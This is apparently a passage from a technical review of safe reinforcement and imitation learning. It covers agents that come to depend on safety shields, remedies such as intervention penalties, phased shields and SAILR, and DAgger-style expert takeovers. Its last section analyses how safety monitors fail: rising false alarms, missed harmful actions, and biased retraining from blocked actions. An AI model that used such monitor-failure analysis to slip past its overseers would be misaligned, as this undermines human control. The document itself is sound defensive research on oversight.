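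An agent protected throughout training has little or no experience of what follows an unsafe action. If none of its data comes from the dangerous states (m = 0), the earlier bound on the error rate, e/m, sets no limit. The agent may also never have had a reason to avoid the unsafe action.

An overseer that chooses better substitutes for the actions it blocks can leave the agent less prepared to work alone. When the filter replaced crossing the work area with waiting, which earned only 2, the robot had a reason to learn to propose the short corridor. If the filter instead replaces every crossing with the short corridor, proposing either route earns 7, so training favours neither and the finished policy may propose either one. Both policies lead to the same behaviour while the filter is on, but once it is removed, the policy that proposes crossing drives the robot through the work area.

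### Testing for dependence

Hamilton and colleagues test whether a trained agent depends on its overseer by freezing the policy and running it on the same task with the overseer on and then off. If success or reward falls sharply without the overseer, the agent is dependent.

Their agents learned to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers trained ten agents with different random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm (PPO or SAC), overseer and training method, and tested each trained agent 100 times. In the docking tasks, the craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. It also had to obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer.

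The table covers the PPO agents in two-dimensional docking. Their overseer simulated taking each proposed action and then handing control to a backup controller. If the simulation broke a limit, the overseer switched to the backup.

| Training method | Success, overseer on | Success, overseer off | Violations per run, overseer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No overseer, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
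| Overseer, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Overseer, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Overseer, executed action stored | 2% | 0% | 90 |

When the overseer was turned off, the agents trained with it and no penalty fell from 92% to 34%, and agents that had never trained with an overseer fell from 73% to 27%. The first drop is therefore not clear evidence that training with the overseer taught agents to rely on it. Neither group had lost reward for speeding during training, so neither had much reason to slow down. The on/off test shows whether an agent needs the overseer, but developers must also test agents trained without one to learn whether training with the overseer caused that need.

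The agents penalised for interventions are better evidence that the overseer had a harmful effect. Without it, they docked in 46% of runs, against 93% for agents that had trained alone with a penalty for violations. However, the penalty was only 0.001 for a step with an intervention, compared with at least 0.1 for a step over the maximum speed. With the overseer on, the trained agents triggered about 108 interventions per run, for a total penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work.

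The same small penalty was enough in three dimensions. The penalised agents succeeded in 89% of runs with the overseer and 92% without it, and averaged about one violation per run when alone. Agents trained with the overseer but no penalty did badly in both conditions, succeeding in 50% and 44% of runs.

Under most training methods, the pendulum agents did not come to depend on the overseer. PPO agents trained with the overseer scored just as well without it. The reward in this task was highest when the pendulum was upright and still, so an agent that pursued reward also stayed within the safety limit. The exception was PPO with the executed action stored, which distorts on-policy updates. Without the overseer, those agents' average score fell from 851 to 307 out of 1,000, and they lasted 65 of 200 steps on average.

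### The type of overseer and the random seed

Hamilton and colleagues repeated the docking tests with other overseers. Some used a safe zone defined in advance instead of a simulation, and some made the smallest safe correction instead of handing control to the backup. These are the success rates of PPO agents in two dimensions, with the overseer on and then off:

| Overseer | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
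|---|---|---|
| Predefined zone, backup controller | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Simulation, backup controller | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Predefined zone, smallest correction | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Simulation, smallest correction | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

The researchers recommend a backup controller that steps in only at the last moment. They suggest that this leaves the agent more freedom to explore, while small corrections near every boundary give it many similar experiences.

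The first row also shows why the test has to count violations. Switching off the overseer barely changed the success of agents without a penalty, but they then broke a limit on about 155 of 230 steps. The penalised agents averaged about one violation per run.

Chance also affects the result. Hamilton and colleagues found that some agents became dependent and others did not under the same training method, which they attributed to the random seed. If two proposals earn the robot in the earlier example the same reward, small random differences in its starting parameters and early exploration can determine which one it learns to make.

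They cite the large standard deviations as evidence of this variation, but for success rates, these don't measure how much results differ between seeds. A success rate of 34% has a standard deviation of 0.47 over individual runs whether a few agents always succeed or all ten succeed about a third of the time. A developer needs the results for each agent, especially the one that will be deployed.

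The study found dependence on the overseer more often with PPO than with SAC. That comparison is weak for two-dimensional docking, where no group of SAC agents succeeded in more than 6% of runs even with an overseer, so removing it could hardly lower their success rate.

### Large penalties can fail too

The intervention penalty in the docking tasks was small, but a larger one doesn't always solve the problem. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked the corridors that were too dangerous.

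Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave them a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, as much as for losing the game. The agent received this penalty even for actions it had not tried. After training, the researchers ran each policy for 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one. The table gives the number of wins for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent:

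| Training method | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict informed shield | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive informed shield | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, all four policies did about equally well, so testing them only that way would have missed the difference between them. When the shield was removed, the policy trained without one won 43 fewer games, and the policy trained with the ordinary shield won 208 fewer. Penalties reduced that drop to between 143 and 184 games. The gaps are much too large to come from luck in the games, but the comparison seems to use one policy per method, so luck in training could explain part of them.

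Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed penalties came too early to be useful. The shield penalised an action that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas the unshielded agent lost reward when it crashed and could more easily learn what had caused it. A more cautious agent, which got no reward for cutting off its opponent, produced a similar ranking, although the strict informed shield helped it considerably. The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it after training.

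The agent trained without a shield learned from its crashes to avoid collisions, and it earned less reward during training than any of the shielded agents. Crashes are harmless in Snake but would rule out this approach for many physical robots.

### Phasing the shield out

A compromise is to let the agent experience a few unsafe actions while the shield still prevents most of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tried this in six small grid worlds where the agent could not observe the full state. The tasks included finding the exit of a maze with hidden traps and escaping from a faster robot.

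Their shield removed unsafe actions before the agent chose, so the agent got no feedback about them at all while the shield was on. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, the researchers either switched the shield off or began to apply it with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning throughout. These are the numbers of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six worlds, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE:

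| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the agent committed half as many violations after training as an agent that had never used one. Carr and colleagues explain that the shielded agent had already found the rare rewards in these worlds, so it had a workable route when the shield was removed. Phasing the shield out reduced violations much further, and the agent's reward stayed close to that of an agent with a permanent shield.

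The gradual method works because even rare accidents can strongly affect what the agent learns. An agent that steps into a trap in the maze loses 1,000 points. At p = 0.9, the shield blocks nine in ten attempts to do so, so a policy that always heads for the trap loses an average of about 100 points per attempt. That can be enough to change the policy while the shield still prevents most accidents. If the agent learns to avoid the trap before p falls much further, it has few accidents later.

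These results don't measure dependence the way the docking tests do, because the agents could still learn from their mistakes after the shield was removed, which a frozen policy could not. The method also allows some real violations, an average of 27 in training. That may be tolerable in a simulator or when the shield guards against minor damage, but even one would be too many if the hazard could kill someone.

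### Training under interventions for use without them

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method designed to let the agent run without its overseer after training. SAILR needs a backup policy that is safe from the usual starting states, but this policy doesn't have to be good at the task.

Let F(s, a) be the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. Let F(s, backup) be the risk if the backup takes over immediately. The overseer intervenes when

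F(s, a) − F(s, backup) > η

where η is a threshold. This difference is called an advantage, here an advantage in risk. With η = 5 percentage points and a backup risk of 2%, the overseer allows a proposal with a 6% risk and overrides one with a 10% risk. If a crash is already unavoidable, both risks are 100% and the difference is zero, so the overseer leaves the agent alone. A rule based on total risk would intervene there to no purpose.

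When the overseer intervenes, the backup steers the real robot to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the run ended at the override with a reward of −1. Every ordinary step earns between 0 and 1, so an overridden agent loses 1 plus all the reward it could have earned afterwards. An override is therefore penalized more than an actual accident, which ends the rewards but carries no extra penalty.

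Suppose training produces a policy within ε of the best possible score in this modified task. Wagener and colleagues prove that, when the policy runs alone, its risk is at most

F(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here γ is the discount factor and σ limits how far the risk estimate can be too optimistic at any one step. The policy's total reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

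2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the probability that the overseer would have overridden the comparison policy, with later steps counting for less. If the best safe policy never triggers an override, P is zero and the agent gives up almost nothing. If the best route runs through states that the overseer blocks, the agent may never learn it.

The safety guarantee is demanding in practice. With γ = 0.99, the maximum total reward is 100. Suppose the backup has a 1% risk, σ and η are zero, and the policy scores within 0.5 of the best possible total. That is excellent by the usual standards of reinforcement learning, but the bound guarantees only that the risk is at most 51%. A threshold of η = 0.05 would add 5 to the bound, making it uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

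The guarantee also requires the overseer to allow at least one action wherever it blocks others. Otherwise the agent can't avoid every override, and the best policy may be to collect reward quickly and accept the penalty at the end. The advantage rule meets this condition if the backup chooses from the same actions as the agent, since the least risky action is never riskier than the backup's. If the backup has an external kill switch, an extra assumption is needed.

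One experiment shows why this condition matters. A simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple overseer predicted the height after the next action and intervened if it was too close to a limit. Over eight random seeds, this overseer prevented every violation in training, but the policies were consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think its rule sometimes left no permitted action. Overseers that looked several steps ahead allowed a few violations in training, but their policies were consistently safe without them.

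In the other task, a simulated robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay within a narrower area. On this task, SAILR earned more reward than the comparison methods, was safer after training and had fewer violations during training. On the half-cheetah, it performed about as well after training as constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe-learning method, but had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training.

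### Tests since 2025

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a real humanoid robot. The policy was trained in simulation with a safety filter and a reward adjusted for how well each proposed action met the safety condition. The filter prevented accidents, while the reward gave the policy a reason to stop relying on the filter. After training, a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. The researchers wanted to avoid running a filter on the robot because it has limited computing power and noisy sensors.

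The safety proof covers the filtered actions in training. The evidence for the unfiltered policy comes from experiments. In those experiments, the simulator also varied the physical conditions so that the policy could handle differences between the simulation and the real robot.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* trains the policy by alternating one step that copies the demonstrations with a block of steps that move the policy's outputs towards the actions the filter would have substituted. In an autonomous racing task, this reduced the share of runs with a violation from 15% to 1% without slowing the car, and no filter was active at run time. Training with the best penalty on violations instead left about six times as many runs with a violation.

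The method's theory guarantees at most that violations disappear in the states seen during training, and the racing task did not meet its assumptions. The researchers attribute the improvement in that task to the data the car collected during training. As the policy became safer, the car presumably visited states more like those it would meet when driving without the overseer.

### Choosing between penalties, phasing out and SAILR

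None of these studies compares the three remedies on the same task, but the remedies differ in what they let the agent learn. A penalty for interventions is the easiest to add and needs no real accidents, but its size has to suit the task. When the penalty was too small, the drone's score fell from 214.1 with its filter to 31.2 without it. In Snake, even a penalty equal to the one for losing the game was not enough.

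SAILR also penalizes overrides, but it ends the run too, so the agent loses more when more reward is still available. An agent that could earn another 50 points loses 51 from an override, and nobody has to tune that number. This makes SAILR a better choice when a reliable backup exists and accidents in training are unacceptable. It is less suitable when an overcautious overseer would block the best route, because the agent would keep avoiding that route after the overseer was gone. Phasing the shield out instead lets the agent discover that a blocked action was harmless.

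Only the gradual method gives the agent direct experience beyond the overseer's limits. SAILR discards everything after an override, and a penalised agent sees only how the overseer resolves the situation. Agents trained in either of these ways may learn to avoid dangerous states without learning how to leave them, so they may have no useful response if a gust of wind or a sensor fault pushes them over the limit. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* artificially generates dangerous states, which is one way to give an agent some practice in recovery without real accidents.

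## Can expert corrections prepare an agent for the states overrides create?

An agent that has only learned to avoid overrides may not have learned how to act after one. An expert can help by showing the right action in the states the agent reaches. The standard method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced to keep cloned policies' errors from compounding.

### DAgger step by step

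The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. Every later round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
3. Add the states and the expert's answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert's answers, called labels, don't affect the run. If the policy steers towards the edge of a track, it continues that way, while the labels record how to steer back from each point.

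Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the two games where extra demonstrations had failed to help. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the policy learned to get free of obstacles because it kept running into them and the expert labelled those positions.

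In an optional variant, the expert also overrides the policy on a random share of steps during data collection. When that share halved every round, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, compared with 2,980 when the policy always acted for itself after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario from places where he was stuck and would otherwise have added thousands of near-identical examples to the data. When the share fell by only a tenth per round, the policy learned much more slowly.

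To prepare an agent for a particular overseer, the developer has to keep that overseer on while collecting the runs that an expert will label. Suppose the corridor robot's developers have 1,000 recorded runs, 20 of them through the detour D. They close corridor C, let the overseer turn the robot away 100 times, and have an expert label those runs. The share of runs through D rises from 2% to about 11%, and the new labels begin exactly where the override leaves the robot. The expert also has to know about the overseer. If the expert still labels the junction "enter C", the robot will learn to keep proposing a blocked action.

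### What querying an expert can guarantee

DAgger trains the policy directly to reduce e, the error rate on states the policy visits itself, which appears in the earlier bound uHe. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uH rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uHe plus a constant. In this result, e is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if one policy can fit all of them. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training objective, which neural networks generally don't have.

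On some tasks, querying the expert doesn't help. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a worst-case shortfall on the order of |S|H²/N, for |S| states and N runs of H steps, that applies even if the learner can ask about every state it visits. Behaviour cloning from N demonstrations already achieves this rate if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

The limit arises because the expert can label only states that occur during the runs. If a state has a 1-in-N chance of occurring at a given step, there is about a 37% chance that it never occurs at that step in N runs. With many such states, the chance of reaching an unlabelled one at a given step is on the order of |S|/N. This can happen at any of the H steps, and in the hardest tasks a wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the run, which can be as much as H. Multiplying |S|/N by the H steps and by a loss of up to H gives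 |S|H²/N.

The last factor is smaller if mistakes are cheap to repair. Later papers write μ for the quantity that Ross and colleagues call u. A task is μ-recoverable if, for every state s and action a,

V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ μ

V(s) is the reward the expert would still collect from s, and Q(s, a) is what remains if the agent takes action a first and the expert then takes over. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, give DAgger's rate under this condition as

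μ|S|H/N

and credit Nived Rajaraman and co-workers with proving its advantage over behaviour cloning in 2021. A wrong guess now costs at most μ instead of up to H, so the rate is smaller by a factor of H/μ. For H = 100 and μ = 2, that is 50 times smaller. With 50 states and 10,000 runs, the shortfall would be 1 instead of 50, ignoring constants.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates the condition with three small tasks. Behaviour cloning's total error can grow quadratically with the horizon H in all three, even where the expert could recover in a single step. DAgger's total error grows as kHe where recovery takes k steps, but DAgger does no better than cloning where recovery is impossible.

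Liu and colleagues point out that high-risk settings often aren't recoverable, and those are the settings where developers most want an overseer. But a safety filter can make a task more recoverable. If it blocks a command that would send a vehicle over a cliff, the vehicle stays somewhere the expert could still continue from. So even if μ is close to H without the filter, it may be small as long as the filter stays on.

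The value of interaction also depends on how one counts the expert's effort. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the work by Foster, Block and Misra behind the milder horizon results above, counts whole runs and finds log-loss cloning optimal in the settings it studies. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels instead. Their algorithm runs the current policy, asks the expert about one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates at once. If the learner chooses among B policies that include the expert's, its shortfall after n labels is at most on the order of

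μH · log B / n

Suppose one label costs as much as C recorded steps of a demonstration. For the same money, behaviour cloning has a bound of RH · log B / (Cn), where R is the maximum reward of a run, so interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. With R = 100 and μ = 2, a label could cost up to nearly 50 times as much as a recorded step before the advantage disappeared. On four simulated movement tasks with trained networks as experts, the algorithm matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

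### Taking over instead of labelling

People find it hard to label a robot's actions after the fact. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate that a 30-second task at 20 commands a second needs 600 labels per run, each a guess at the right movement in six dimensions. Many systems therefore have a person take control of the robot instead. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person decides when to take over, and the developer trains on the person's actions and discards the robot's own.

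A takeover changes which states the data contain, because the expert's actions move the robot. Suppose a car drifts 10 centimetres further from its lane centre at every step. Under DAgger, the car keeps drifting and the expert labels every position on the way out, including those at 60 and 70 centimetres. If a driver takes over at 50 centimetres and steers back, the data contain no positions beyond 50. They include positions at 40 and 30 centimetres, but the car is already pointing inwards there, so those positions don't show how to stop it drifting outwards.

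An agent trained on takeover data mostly learns how to recover from the point where the expert stepped in. It learns much less about how to avoid reaching that point, especially if the expert is slow to step in.

### Late takeovers

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how an expert's slow reactions affect the policy an agent learns. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the expert stepped in. The expert was a trained policy that intervened once the humanoid's recent errors added up to a set threshold. The humanoid's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Its termination rate was about three times as high with long delays as with short ones.

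Zhu and colleagues also had people supervise simulated cars. Some reacted too slowly, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. In their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the expert rates how late each takeover was on a four-point scale. The method then compares pairs of short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the expert was at least as tolerant of errors in the first as in the second. From many pairs, the method estimates a cost for each action. The policy learns to copy the expert where expert data exist and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere else, including in the moments before a takeover.

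After training, the cars drove without help:

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance travelled (simulator units) | 510 | 928 |
| Highway | Runs ending in a crash or off the road | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Runs completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Runs ending in a crash or off the road | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | Runs completed | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection | Runs ending in a crash or off the road | 45% | 40% |

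LfDI had more information because it used the ratings and some extra runs without a supervisor. Its cars still covered 833 units on the highway without the extra runs, and 706 with much rougher ratings. An older method, which assumes that supervisors take over promptly, treated many of the states before a late takeover as good, and its cars finished none of their highway runs safely.

### When to call the expert

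An expert who takes over early doesn't always provide the most useful training data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms facing a changed task, such as a drawer with an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. After taking over, the expert finished the run. The researchers compared six takeover points by retraining copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions from each. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert had taken over at the start, and in 78% when the expert had waited until step 80.

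An expert who takes over at the start uses much of the budget on opening the drawer, which the robot could already do. In the humanoid experiment, a "prompt" takeover meant soon after an error, and the expert handed control back once it was safe. Both results favour taking over shortly before or just after the agent reaches the part of the task it can't do.

TimelyDAgger decides when to call the expert by monitoring the policy's internal representation of images and instructions. It calls the expert when this representation differs from those in successful demonstrations by more than a threshold, which it adjusts after each takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the call came too late, so the threshold falls. If the robot would have done much the same as the expert, the call came too early, so the threshold rises.

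Expert takeovers can be no better as training data than complete demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues compared four ways to collect expert data across 15 combinations of task and robot model. They used a scripted expert, gave each method the same number of expert actions, and tested the retrained policies without expert help. Complete demonstrations gave an average success rate of 49%. Takeovers triggered by a failure rule, which stood in for a human supervisor, gave 47% and did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations. An earlier automatic method reached 52%, and TimelyDAgger reached 70%.

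Some agents learn to request help by predicting when a person would step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* trains a score to be low for the expert's actions and high for agent actions that differ clearly from them. It also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before the mistake happens. With older methods, the agent asks when several copies of its policy disagree, so it can miss a state where all the copies make the same mistake.

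In a driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of a simulated expert's time. The adaptive method then succeeded in 82% of test runs without the expert, close to the expert's own 84%. Two methods based on disagreement succeeded in 60% and 58%, and HG-DAgger in 61%. The time the expert spent watching counted toward HG-DAgger's limit, so it received only about 900 expert actions, compared with about 1,900 for the adaptive method.

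Liu and colleagues derive a rule for when to intervene from the cost of mistakes. A teacher steps in only if the agent's action would lose more than p in future reward. If this happens on a share δ of steps, and the retrained policy's error rate on the stored takeover steps is e, the extra cost is at most

pH + δeH²

With H = 100, p = 0.01, δ = 2% and e = 1%, this is 3, whereas the H²e bound for behaviour cloning is 100. A higher threshold reduces takeovers but lets more small mistakes pass. The rule needs an estimate of how much reward each action would lose, which a human supervisor can judge only roughly.

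### Using the steps the expert didn't take

The derivation of this rule assumes that retraining leaves the policy unchanged wherever the teacher didn't step in. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail badly when the developer trains only on takeovers and discards the robot's own steps. The new policy may then behave differently where the old one did well, and so make new mistakes.

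Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) draws half of every training batch from the expert's steps and half from the robot's. If the robot took 9,000 steps and the expert 1,000, each expert step counts nine times as much as a robot step. The policy learns the difficult parts of the task from the expert's steps, while the robot's steps keep it close to its earlier behaviour.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that threaded a rod through a ring or loaded a coffee machine. One person supervised the first task and three the second. Each began with 30 demonstrations and added three rounds of takeovers, with about the same number of human actions for every method. These are the final success rates:

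| Training method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger (expert steps only) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, no reweighting | 74.7% | n/a |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

After the first round of corrections on the threading task, HG-DAgger's success rate was 57.3%, no better than before. This is consistent with new failures replacing old ones, but a success rate doesn't measure where failures occur. The difference between HG-DAgger and IWR came mainly from the training method. On the coffee task, IWR reached 85.6% when trained on the data collected for HG-DAgger, while HG-DAgger reached 71.6% on IWR's data.

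The robot's steps in IWR's training data include those that led to the takeover, so the policy learns to copy these mistakes along with the robot's good actions. Reinforcement learning can instead use the same steps to teach the agent what to avoid. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++* that RLIF turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward, so the expert's own actions don't have to be nearly optimal. With a reward of −1 at the takeover and a discount factor of 0.95, an action that made the takeover inevitable ten steps earlier has an expected penalty of about 0.6. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the early mistake, even though the expert never demonstrated how. But as the lunar lander showed, avoiding interventions isn't the same as completing the task, and a late takeover makes it harder to identify the action responsible.

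### Multiplying a few corrections

An expert may need to correct many similar mistakes before the data cover most of them. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) reduced this work by adapting a few human corrections to new situations. The robots often failed because their estimate of an object's position was wrong. The system moves the object, gives the robot a new wrong estimate, and runs the policy until it makes a mistake. It then takes a recorded human recovery, shifts it to fit the object's true position, and replays it. If the robot completes the task, the system adds the recovery to the training data.

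Ten human corrections became 1,000 in this way. The table shows success over 50 simulated trials:

| Data added to the original training set | Nut insertion | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human corrections | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 generated corrections, recorded mistakes only | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 generated corrections, new mistakes included | 98% | 70% | 80% |

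Much of the gain came from running the policy to find new mistakes, as the last two rows show. A generated correction helped less than a human one. On the assembly task, 100 generated corrections gave a success rate of 24%, while 100 human corrections gave 46%. But the 100 human corrections took 30 minutes to collect, while the original ten took under four minutes. The 1,000 corrections generated from those ten did better than either set of 100.

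A developer could use the same procedure for overrides by running the policy with its safety filter in simulation and adapting human recoveries to the positions where the filter leaves the robot. The method suits rigid objects and slow movements, and it requires the objects' positions while generating data. The robot must also be able to detect that something has gone wrong. In most of these tests, the robot got the object's true position by touching it.

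### After the expert leaves

A policy that succeeds when an expert can step in may still depend on the expert. In UniIntervene++, a robot arm learns by reinforcement learning while a scheduler decides whether the learned policy or an automatic helper acts. Helpers or people controlled the arm on 56% of training steps on average, so success in training was weak evidence of what the policy could do alone. The system therefore sets aside regular periods in which the policy acts without automatic help. It lengthens these periods after repeated good progress and shortens them when the arm strays too far or becomes unsafe.

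On one of five real tasks, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate when acting alone rose from zero to 88%. Across all five tasks, success after training averaged 90%, compared with 84% for the best earlier methods. People controlled under 1% of training steps. Lin and colleagues did not test how much the unassisted periods contributed to these results.

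The driving and robot-arm results above also come from policies working alone, so expert corrections can produce agents that don't need the expert for ordinary runs. But those agents aren't always safe. For example, the highway cars trained with LfDI still crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, even after more than 2,200 takeovers. Average success is also weak evidence of how an agent would handle states the expert always prevented, such as being more than 50 centimetres off course in the drifting-car example.

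A developer can test whether the finished policy can recover alone by saving the states in which the expert took over and restarting the policy from each of them in simulation. Repeating the test from states slightly beyond these would show how quickly the policy loses its ability to recover.

Corrections also prepare an agent only for the kinds of states where the expert gave them. In TimelyDAgger, the expert finishes every run, so the policy never has to continue after a takeover during data collection. With IWR, the person hands control back in a state where the robot is likely to succeed. A safety filter doesn't select for such states and may return control with the arm in an awkward position beside an obstacle. None of these experiments added a separate filter after training, so their success rates may not hold under one. If the deployed agent will have a filter, the expert's corrections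 should include runs where that filter has already intervened.

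## How do overrides affect the monitor's own accuracy?

A monitor's overrides can take the agent into states that the monitor's own training data don't cover. Overrides also remove evidence, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

### Judging the states after an override

A monitor can miss a harmful action or block a safe one, and either error can be more common in use than in tests. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tuned several monitors for simulated robot arms to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. A monitor that counted the time since the arm last moved noticeably raised false alarms in 7.25% of new runs of the same tasks. Another monitor, which read the policy's internal representations, had an average false alarm rate of 26.5% on tasks missing from its training data.

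DeAction is an existing monitor for desktop agents. Its developers reported 84% accuracy on their own benchmark. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested it on theirs, its accuracy was 58% and it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since on the second benchmark the monitor must also separate unsafe actions from harmless but irrelevant ones.

New tasks caused the shift in both cases. No published study seems to have measured a monitor's error rates before and after its own overrides, so the usual size of the effect is unknown. Such a study would need a lot of data. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions in ordinary states and 10% after overrides. With 200 harmful proposals in each group, the difference would be only about 1.9 standard errors. If 4.5% of proposals after overrides are harmful, finding 200 harmful ones would take about 4,400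 labelled proposals.

Mistaken overrides can also lead to more mistaken overrides. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions in familiar states, the chance of at least one wrong block in ten safe steps is about 10%. If the rate rises to 10% after an override, the chance over the next ten safe steps is about 65%. Each new block may also take the agent further from the states in the monitor's data.

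Even a small rise in false alarms can make a monitor not worth using. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' settings, an alarm made the robot stop and start again. Catching a failing run early saved time equal to about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, nearly 14 times as much. Successful runs were also six times as common as failures. The first monitor would have had to keep false alarms below 1.01% to save time overall. However, all the failures were runs that timed out, and far more false alarms could be justified if an overseer prevents injuries.

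A learned safety filter can fail in unfamiliar states because it relies on its own predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the filter's model simulates the car driving into that region, the simulated car jumps to a safe position, so the filter would approve the move.

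The training data can also lack the actions that the monitor must evaluate in use. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that learns from the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp a bag. The filter then has to evaluate a task policy that drags the bag along a table.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to illustrate selective labels, where a decision determines which outcomes become known. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients go on to have a definitive test.

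A monitor creates the same problem with every block. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 45 are harmful, and the monitor blocks 100:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Executed | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| All proposed | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 40 of the 45 harmful actions, or 89%, but the developer can't calculate this from outcomes. The records contain 895 harmless actions, five harmful ones and 100 blocked actions with no observed outcome. From these records alone, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the blocked actions was harmful, to 95% (100 of 105), if all of them were.

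If the developer retrains the monitor on only the 900 executed actions, 0.6% of the training examples are harmful, compared with 4.5% of all proposed actions. A new monitor that approved everything would be correct on 99.4% of these examples. If it replaced the old monitor, it would let through 45 harmful actions per 1,000 instead of five. The training data also don't show that 60 of the blocks were mistakes.

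Counting every blocked action as harmful would be no better. The data would then contain 105 actions marked harmful, 60 of them wrongly, so the new monitor would learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. The developer could instead keep the old monitor and train a second one to catch the harmful actions it misses. That avoids the collapse in safety but leaves the 60 mistaken blocks in place.

Statistical corrections exist for data selected by a known rule. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that they fail if the decision also depended on something missing from the records. For example, a human overseer might block a robot's movement after hearing a strange noise that no sensor recorded. Corrections also need some executed examples of each kind of action. If the monitor blocks every command that deletes files, a model trained on the outcomes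 has to extrapolate to deletions from other commands.

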